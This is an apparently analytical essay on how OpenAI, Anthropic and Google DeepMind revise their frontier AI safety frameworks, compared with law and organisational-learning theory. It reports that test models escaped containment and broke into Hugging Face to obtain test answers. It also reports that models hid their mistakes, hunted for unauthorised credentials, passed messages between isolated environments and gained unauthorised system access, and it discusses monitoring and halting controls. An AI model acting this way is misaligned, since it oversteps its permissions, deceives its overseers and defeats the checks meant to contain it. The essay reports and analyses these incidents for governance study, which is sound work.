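OpenAI has changed how it treats its models several times in response to test results, without changing its framework. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on these challenges rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The company then began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. In August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra and assessments by experts, it concluded that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. It paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

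OpenAI had written both thresholds long before, so it only had to apply them, which is what a framework is for. This is single-loop learning, like a thermostat responding to a fixed setting.

Test results have led Anthropic to change its safety framework more often, mainly when the results were hard to interpret. In February 2026 the company struggled to show that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its junior researcher threshold, and it removed the threshold later that month. Inconclusive biology trials were also among its reasons for version 3.0. The British policymakers Hall studied likewise lost faith in the Keynesian framework only when it could no longer explain the results. But an ambiguous result can also be convenient for a company, because it provides a defensible reason to rewrite a threshold the company might otherwise have to obey.

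### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test answers. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July and called the incident "unprecedented". The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

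OpenAI had received warnings before the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Staff noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided to let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment, which had helped teach them the behaviour. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs.

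Argyris and Schön would ask how long people had known about the problem and what had kept them from acting, as they did about the innovation that needed 275 signatures. OpenAI has publicly answered the first question, which is unusual and to its credit. The decision on 27 June is relevant to the second, because the people on call saw the alert and let the test continue. Better detection alone would therefore not have prevented the attack.

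### What OpenAI changed at once

On 18 August, OpenAI cited the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

By then the company had already made substantial changes. Right after the incident, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It put stronger barriers around such work. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

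OpenAI changed its monitoring most. It had concentrated monitoring on its main training runs and on the models its staff used, because it considered those the riskiest. The prototype that escaped was not under this monitoring, and Constantin reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the prototype could do. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

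In June, the test continued because nobody on call saw enough reason to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts, staff would have had to justify continuing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't.

Most of these changes correct assumptions. OpenAI had assumed that its test environment would contain its models and that models needed less monitoring during testing than in use. Both assumptions were wrong, but the harms OpenAI wanted to prevent stayed the same. Argyris and Schön (1996) call this single-loop learning, in which an organization changes its strategies or assumptions but not the values behind them.

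OpenAI's slowdown comes closer to a change of aim. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) quotes Kai Chen, a research lead on the company's alignment team, as saying that the AI industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". A company that accepts delay for this reason has put safety ahead of speed where it had previously done the opposite. But OpenAI called the slowdown temporary, and Chen attributed the incidents partly to weak internal controls, which a company can fix without rethinking how fast it wants to go.

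### No new version yet

By early December 2026, OpenAI had published a series of separate statements but no revised Preparedness Framework. In September it set out a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and added that the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it gave four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a role in checking its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

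Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use inside the company and release. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that these safeguards include training models without an internet connection, automatically stopping a job if monitoring finds that a model has got online, and being able to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

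OpenAI's practice has changed a great deal, while its main policy still has its April 2025 text. This is the reverse of what mostly worries Argyris and Schön, which is organisations that change what they say and carry on as before. In one way OpenAI's case is better, because a change in behaviour is stronger evidence of learning than a change in wording. But anyone who wants to know OpenAI's current rules has to assemble them from several web pages, and if the company later relaxed one of them, no change log would record it.

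The other two companies have not revised their frameworks since the incident either. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April. All fifteen published versions therefore predate the public account of the most serious incident OpenAI has reported.

### The risks named in law

Lawmakers have also drawn up lists of risks. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as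 a whole, and does not set a minimum number of deaths.

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to disclose how they manage risk, according to CIO Dive. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

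New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

| Risk | EU Code | California SB 53 | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
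| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | For research only | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | If no human oversees the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly for research only | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Under loss of control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google DeepMind's list is the only one that includes every risk in the European code. Companies' frameworks and the law can also differ in the scale of harm they cover. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that killed sixty people would count as a catastrophe under California law, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill thousands.

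### Did any category follow the law?

Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation category is the strongest candidate for a change prompted by regulation. The company added it two months after the final code came out and gave it the same name the code uses. The same announcement describes misaligned models in terms that nearly match the code's definition of loss of control. Google cited its own research as the reason for adding manipulation, but it could still have chosen the timing and wording with a regulator in mind.

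The law explains the other additions less well. Anthropic added AI research in October 2024, before the EU published the first draft of its code. Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment after the early drafts, which already discussed loss of control, but before the final text. Anthropic added a row on misaligned systems in February 2026, when both the code and California's law were in place, but it had already been writing sabotage reports on its models for its own reasons. Meta added loss of control in April 2026 despite refusing to sign the EU code. California's law also names that risk, so Meta may still have had a legal motive.

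The removals are better evidence of what prompts a revision, and they suggest that companies were not fitting their lists to the law. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list less than two months after California's law took effect, although that law and the European code both name them. OpenAI removed persuasion when the EU's draft code, as Fortune reported, treated tests for disinformation as voluntary. It did not restore the category after the final code named harmful manipulation.

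The law probably influenced one new category, and at most a few. Its clearer effect was that companies wrote extra documents.

### Separate documents for legal duties

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the framework applies the relevant parts of its existing approach to "specific regulatory obligations". It explains that the Preparedness Framework is also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the amounts of computing power at which laws begin to apply. Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may exceed or differ from legal requirements.

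There is a good argument for keeping a company's voluntary safety policy separate from its legal one. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so if the two were the same document, every ambitious promise in it would become a liability, and the company's lawyers would advise it to promise less. But the split also protects companies from being held to what they have said. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law, relying on the wording of the Preparedness Framework. Three months later OpenAI had a separate document for that law. The timing does not prove why OpenAI did this, since it also had European duties to meet, but anyone making the same kind of accusation now has a less demanding text to rely on.

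Every company with two such documents has a different list of risks in each. OpenAI lists manipulation in only one of them. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no row for it, so whether Anthropic treats cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk depends on which document one reads. The earlier count, in which five of twelve revisions changed the list, covers only the voluntary policies. If it included legal documents, OpenAI would count as having widened its list in 2026.

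Some of that widening exists only in the headings. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a category for all four types of CBRN weapons, but OpenAI describes the top two capability levels only for biological and chemical threats, in nearly the same words as the Preparedness Framework. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it repeats that it will continue its research. OpenAI added the category because of the law, but its practice apparently didn't change.

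A legal document can also leave some models uncovered. OpenAI's document applies to models it has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. Constantin points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because the company never put it on the market.

### Who looks for the next risk

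Someone has to notice a new danger before a framework can list it. An ongoing search for such dangers is these companies' closest equivalent to built-in double-loop learning, because its purpose is to find dangers missing from the current list.

The people who can act on such a finding are mostly senior insiders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is responsible for its Preparedness Framework, and a board committee oversees the resulting decisions. Seven officers or groups, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer, may propose updates to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI must assess that document at least once a year and publish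 its reasons for any material update within thirty days. Google DeepMind has also promised a yearly review. METR lists plans for updating as a common element of these policies, but a scheduled review doesn't ensure that anyone will raise a new danger.

On paper, the beta version of OpenAI's framework had the best search for new dangers, with a named team responsible and a monthly deadline. The list of Research Categories that replaced this search in version 2 includes sandbagging and undermining safeguards, so OpenAI had been finding new dangers by some route. The arrangement has since become less clear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. In a statement printed by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, a spokesperson said the company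 has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety.

Those three subjects are OpenAI's three Tracked Categories. Whoever is right about the team, the company named someone to handle each danger already on the list but nobody to look for others. The head of safety may do that herself, but she would have to fit it around her other duties, and work done that way tends to get neglected.

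The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a broader search, a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on academics, industry bodies and governments. The search produced the same four risks as the European code. OpenAI may have looked widely and agreed with the regulators, but a result that exactly matches the list the law already required gives little reason to believe that the search could have found anything else. Companies that sign the code must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks. A company can't remove that duty by revising its framework, as it could with the beta's search.

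Anthropic's procedure is more substantive because the company must publicly explain in each Risk Report how it chose the risks it covers. A critic can compare two reports and ask why an obvious danger appears in neither. But Anthropic can satisfy the rule by explaining each time why the four rows in its framework are enough. Google DeepMind has said the least about how it searches for risks but has the best record, adding new categories in two of its three revisions.

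OpenAI's disclosure procedure of September 2026 may matter more than any of these, although it covers incidents rather than risk categories. According to Fried and Sabin, any employee can flag a case of model misbehaviour. The company will report the case publicly within six business days if it needs no further investigation, or within twelve if it needs a little. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish a case can take it to senior leaders. The first six cases included models that concealed their mistakes, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, and passed messages between training environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

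A procedure like this collects the surprises that double-loop learning depends on, and it gives junior staff a way to raise problems that Argyris and Schön often found went unspoken. But OpenAI has not explained how a run of similar incidents would lead to a new category or threshold. The procedure is also voluntary, and complex cases that involve other companies can take longer.

### Learning, compliance and imitation

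Companies can end up with similar policies without any of them having learned much. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell describe three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. Under coercive pressure, an organisation changes because a government, or another body it depends on, expects it to. In mimetic change, it copies others because it is unsure what works. DiMaggio and Powell give the example of Japan's government, which sent officials to study the French courts and the British navy in the late nineteenth century before building its own. In normative change, an organisation's professionals bring in the same ideas as their peers elsewhere because they trained together, belong to the same networks and move between the same employers. DiMaggio and Powell expect all three processes to operate even without evidence that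 the practice makes an organisation work better.

Frontier AI companies meet the conditions unusually well. Nobody knows which safeguards would prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, so it is reasonable for a company to copy a respected rival. The companies also draw on a small circle of experts. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies. METR has since reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and it is one of the outside organisations now checking OpenAI's work. OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved during the Hugging Face incident. Both lessons and mistakes can spread quickly through such a small group.

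The companies dropped self-replication at around the same time and later added misalignment one after another. This timing also looks like imitation, but they were building similar models and seeing similar behaviour, so they would probably have revised at about the same time even without reading one another's policies.

The details separate the explanations better than the dates do. Google DeepMind first based its thresholds for misalignment on a model's ability to reason about its own situation and evade oversight, while Anthropic based its own on how much people rely on a model and what they let it access. Companies that were only copying a category heading would not have needed to define their thresholds so differently. Companies also diverged on manipulation, which OpenAI dropped as a category five months before Google DeepMind added it. By contrast, OpenAI's legal definition of loss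 of control follows the European code almost phrase for phrase, as we would expect under coercive pressure.

Williams and Freund trace the Californian, New York and European rules back to the companies' own frameworks, so when a later framework resembles a law, the idea may have begun with the companies. The companies also try to shape future rules. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. If governments agree, OpenAI's rivals will have to adopt practices that OpenAI introduced in response to its own mistake, and some would do so only to comply with the law.

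Rivals' conduct has clearly prompted one major revision, Anthropic's decision to stop promising a pause. Anthropic changed its rule because it expected its rivals to behave differently from itself, so this was not a case of imitation. DiMaggio and Powell's account explains little here because it covers why organisations copy one another, not why one would lower a standard that the others had never matched.

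The Hugging Face incident is a fairer test than any earlier event of whether companies learn from a surprise or copy each other's rules, because it happened to one company and the others only read about it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also run dangerous tests on unreleased models. If either revises its framework to cover such tests, the new text should show whether it learned or copied. A company that had learned from the incident would report how its own test environments performed when checked, and it might choose a different rule from OpenAI's. A company that was copying would be more likely to adopt the 30-minute limit without explaining why it suits its own systems.

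## Whether the revised text governs decisions

A framework governs a decision if the company would have decided differently under a different text. Following Argyris and Schön, we can test this by inferring the rule a company seems to be using from its actions rather than from what it says it follows. We can compare that rule with the written framework for four decisions made in 2025 and 2026, because the date, the text in force and the action are all public.

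### Cyberattacks at Anthropic

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic named cyberattacks as one of the main kinds of misuse. From October 2024, it listed them in a separate table of abilities that might prove dangerous but did not yet have a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes models that could find new chains of zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't know about), write complex malware, or run large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments". It did not set a threshold, partly because defenders might use the same abilities, which could make stricter safeguards unnecessary.

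Version 3.0 dropped that table in February 2026, and none of the four rows that replaced it is about cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no such row either. Anthropic explains there that it wants the policy to stay focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most", and that its Usage Policy and research on social effects deal with other concerns.

Yet Anthropic now decides who may use its strongest model partly on the basis of the model's cyber capabilities. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had promised only to consider such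 tiered access, and the arrangement was in place nine months after it removed that promise from its policy.

The company's other statements treat cyber risk as an established concern. When Anthropic (2026) launched a programme in October to help defend power grids, water systems and open-source software, it wrote that frontier models can be misused for cyber operations. It added that partners in an earlier effort, Project Glasswing, had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen far enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests for which Anthropic had deliberately switched off the "cyber safeguards" its models normally have.

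So a risk category can exist in practice without being in the text. Anthropic has a stated concern about cyberattacks, safeguards against them and a rule about access, but no published threshold, and several duties in version 3.4 depend on the published list. For example, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks than earlier ones, but only if those risks come from misalignment or automated research. A large increase in hacking ability alone would not trigger this duty. Staff can report breaches of the policy, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural commitments. If Anthropic gave everyone access to Mythos, neither procedure would clearly apply, although the company's separate compliance framework for California's law does cover cyber offence.

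The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the August Risk Report reflected fairly well on Anthropic, but he found it odd that the company left cyberattacks out of its core threat models (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). One defence is that Anthropic reserves its main safety policy for threats to humanity's existence or to the global order, and thinks cyberattacks are less serious than that. This is consistent, but it means that Anthropic restricts its products over harms smaller than those the policy covers.

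### Eight days before ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for CBRN weapons. Its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold, so on 22 May it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had changed the ASL-3 security requirements eight days earlier.

Before version 2.2, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a very capable government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders not working for any government. On its policy page, Anthropic calls this a "minor revision" to a footnote.

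For weapons, Anthropic's reason was that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to put an unguarded model in many people's hands. Anthropic also wrote in the changelog that few employees could steal the weights, so they made little difference to the risk. For automated research, Anthropic worried about sabotage by AI systems rather than theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected at the time that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could comply. He also doubted that the change was minor, since outsiders didn't know how many employees had access to the relevant systems.

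The changelog's argument about weapons is weaker than it looks because it compares how likely jailbreaks and stolen weights are, but not how long the damage from each would last. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it finds one, but if a single employee steals the weights and publishes them, everyone permanently has access to a model without safeguards. Even if few people are in a position to steal the weights, many could end up using them.

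Anthropic's policy also allowed interim measures when ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. If the company's defences against insiders fell short, it could have said so, used those measures and left the standard unchanged. In the changelog, Anthropic argues that the protection was unnecessary but doesn't say whether it could have provided it, so readers can't tell whether the company corrected a mistake in the standard or avoided failing it.

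The episode does suggest that people at Anthropic took the text seriously, because a company that ignored its policy would have had no reason to amend a footnote. But Anthropic changed the text rather than its conduct. Its practice may still have been better than the new rule required. In October 2024 it had published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included a programme against insider threats and a requirement that a colleague approve access to the weights. Version 3.4 addresses insiders again, though at a much higher level of AI capability. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against malicious employees who have "maximal levels of access".

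### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI's 2025 framework largely does not specify the safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI promises only to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI had to act on that promise within a few weeks. On 7 August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported the company's first warning about Astra (*OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities*, 2026). By 19 August, OpenAI was slowing its frontier training (Gonzales, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September (Kovacs, *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, 2026). According to InfoQ, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel in expert-led tests, and had built working attacks on them (*GPT-6 Astra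 Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity*, 2026).

OpenAI's "Critical" rating of Astra is the best evidence among these cases that a framework can bind the company that wrote it. OpenAI judged Astra by a threshold it had set when no model was near it, and gave the model its most restrictive label. Before the evidence was complete, it also paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. The label slowed OpenAI's own work, so it was more than advertising, though it may also help the company sell to people who defend computer networks.

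The framework had much less influence on what OpenAI did next. OpenAI had promised to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it also decided what counted as adequate, so almost any serious set of safeguards would have satisfied the text. A Critical model is also past the High threshold, so OpenAI presumably had to satisfy its ordinary release rule too, but its own leaders decide whether a model meets that rule.

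OpenAI released Astra on terms it worked out during August and September. The terms included tighter security for work on the model and safeguards on its use inside the company. The framework's text has not changed since April 2025, so OpenAI could release its next Critical model on different terms without revising it.

InfoQ notes that the system card reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Monitoring is one of the main ways to catch a model that misbehaves. OpenAI had not written a Critical standard in advance, so it disclosed the decline but no such standard required it to do more. A standard might have set a minimum for monitoring, and OpenAI would then have had to meet the minimum, explain an exception or hold the model back.

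### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Who did this work at OpenAI is disputed. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face, and described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. Apparently nobody lost their job. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

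OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, and says that each subject has research leaders who report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin did not ask OpenAI for comment before publishing an article based on the Financial Times report, and later acknowledged the mistake. The newspaper has not withdrawn its story.

The two sides describe nearly the same arrangement but disagree about whether it is still a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single group now has a view of all the risks. That would matter for a danger that spans subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to escape from a test. But OpenAI warned about Astra roughly a week after the reported break-up and rated it Critical within another month, so the reorganisation did not stop the company from reaching an unwelcome finding about a danger on its list.

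### The research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Within one month, the company, its outside reviewer and its chief executive all published something relevant to that question.

| Date (2026) | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Not met; acceleration below a factor of 2 |
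| 2 November | First amendment to Anthropic's prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review of the Risk Report | Plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, though Anthropic is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Met, on the basis of expected progress |
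| 30 November | Essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Pause in general releases of new frontier models |

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Describing 1.97 as "less than 2" is accurate but not very informative, and Zinner notes that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

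METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which a company can cross without being in immediate danger. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it.

METR also published a broader study of the company on the same day. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the study that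 the company had already crossed its threshold. She works with METR's researchers but took no part in the study. Her conclusion fits the central estimate, but the lower part of the range is consistent with the company not having crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely. But the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its 10 November finding on its expectations of such models, so readers can't see the evidence for that finding.

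The system card and the prospectus are consistent because the card assesses one model, which Anthropic thinks is not close to replacing its research staff, while the prospectus concerns the company's overall rate of progress. Expected progress is worth counting too, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it noticed at least one past acceleration only afterwards.

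More surprisingly, the finding appeared in a document for investors. When Zinner looked two days later, he found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss crossed thresholds in its next Risk Report, which could be months away. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it misleads buyers about a known risk, so securities law probably led Anthropic to disclose the finding sooner than the safety policy would have.

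### Required by the policy and beyond it

Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy sets out work the company plans to do at this level, some of which it had already started or finished. Several of the steps the company took in the autumn of 2026 are not in the policy.

| Step | In version 3.4? |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security research projects | Yes; launched by April |
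| Central logs of all critical AI development, searched by AI for signs of trouble | Yes |
| Systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and inclinations | Yes |
| In-house jailbreak testing that beats the public bug bounty | Yes; completed on 6 October |
| Risk Report on all of this, with at least one outside review | Yes |
| Pause in general releases | No |
| Limits on employees' use of a new model | No |
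| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | No |
| Two-week wait before using a new model to train others | No; Anthropic will experiment with it |

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal on jailbreaks almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own filters for biological weapons and compared the results with what outsiders had found in bug bounties between April and September.

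The policy's stricter duties depend on Anthropic having a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the research threshold. But in November Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold while its newest released model had not. On a strict reading, the duty of outside review therefore did not yet apply to any of its models. The finding could still trigger Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly in the lead, because that promise also covers a model it "will imminently develop".

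Anthropic paused for different reasons. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also restricted its employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. The company thought that, without better safeguards, the model was more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic's most costly safety decision of the year was therefore partly a response to a danger that its safety policy does not list as a risk category.

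The decision resembles the rule that Anthropic gave up in February. It is also in some tension with the company's argument for giving up that rule, which was that a developer who paused alone might leave the world less safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can instead lead by example, because rivals copy responsible practices once these start to attract staff and customers. In his experience, this happens "almost without fail".

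The two positions are partly compatible. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Anthropic kept building models while it delayed releases and internal use. The old rule could also have stopped training until the safeguards were ready. A six-week delay puts little of Anthropic's competitive position at risk. Still, in February the company wrote as if restraint by one developer mostly helps the others, and in November it acted as if other developers might follow its example.

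### Ahead, behind or apart

Anthropic did more than its policy required when it restricted Mythos and when it paused in November. OpenAI followed its policy in handling Astra, then improvised where the policy gave no guidance. In May 2025, Anthropic loosened its policy first and then activated its safeguards under the easier standard. In these four cases, neither company clearly did less than the policy then in force required.

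That last result deserves some suspicion because companies announce their own restraint, while a shortfall usually becomes public only if an outsider finds it or the company admits it. Anthropic admitted a few small lapses in 2024, and the Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI remains in dispute. A company can also avoid a breach by amending the rule in time, as Anthropic may have done with ASL-3, or by leaving the rule unspecified, as OpenAI did for Critical models.

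Overall, the companies more often acted independently of the text than ahead of it or behind it. The frameworks did influence how they classified their models. OpenAI called Astra Critical, and Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold it could have kept calling uncertain. The frameworks had much less influence on what followed from the classification. The companies used grounds outside the text to decide who may use Mythos, how Astra reached the public and how long Anthropic's pause lasts.

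Some of those decisions were stricter than anything in the policies, and people worried about AI risk have reason to welcome them. But if a company never wrote a precaution into its policy, it can withdraw that precaution without publishing a new version, giving a reason or informing its board. Amodei has said that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Version 3.4 doesn't define satisfactory progress, so the company will be in compliance whether it extends the delay or ends it.
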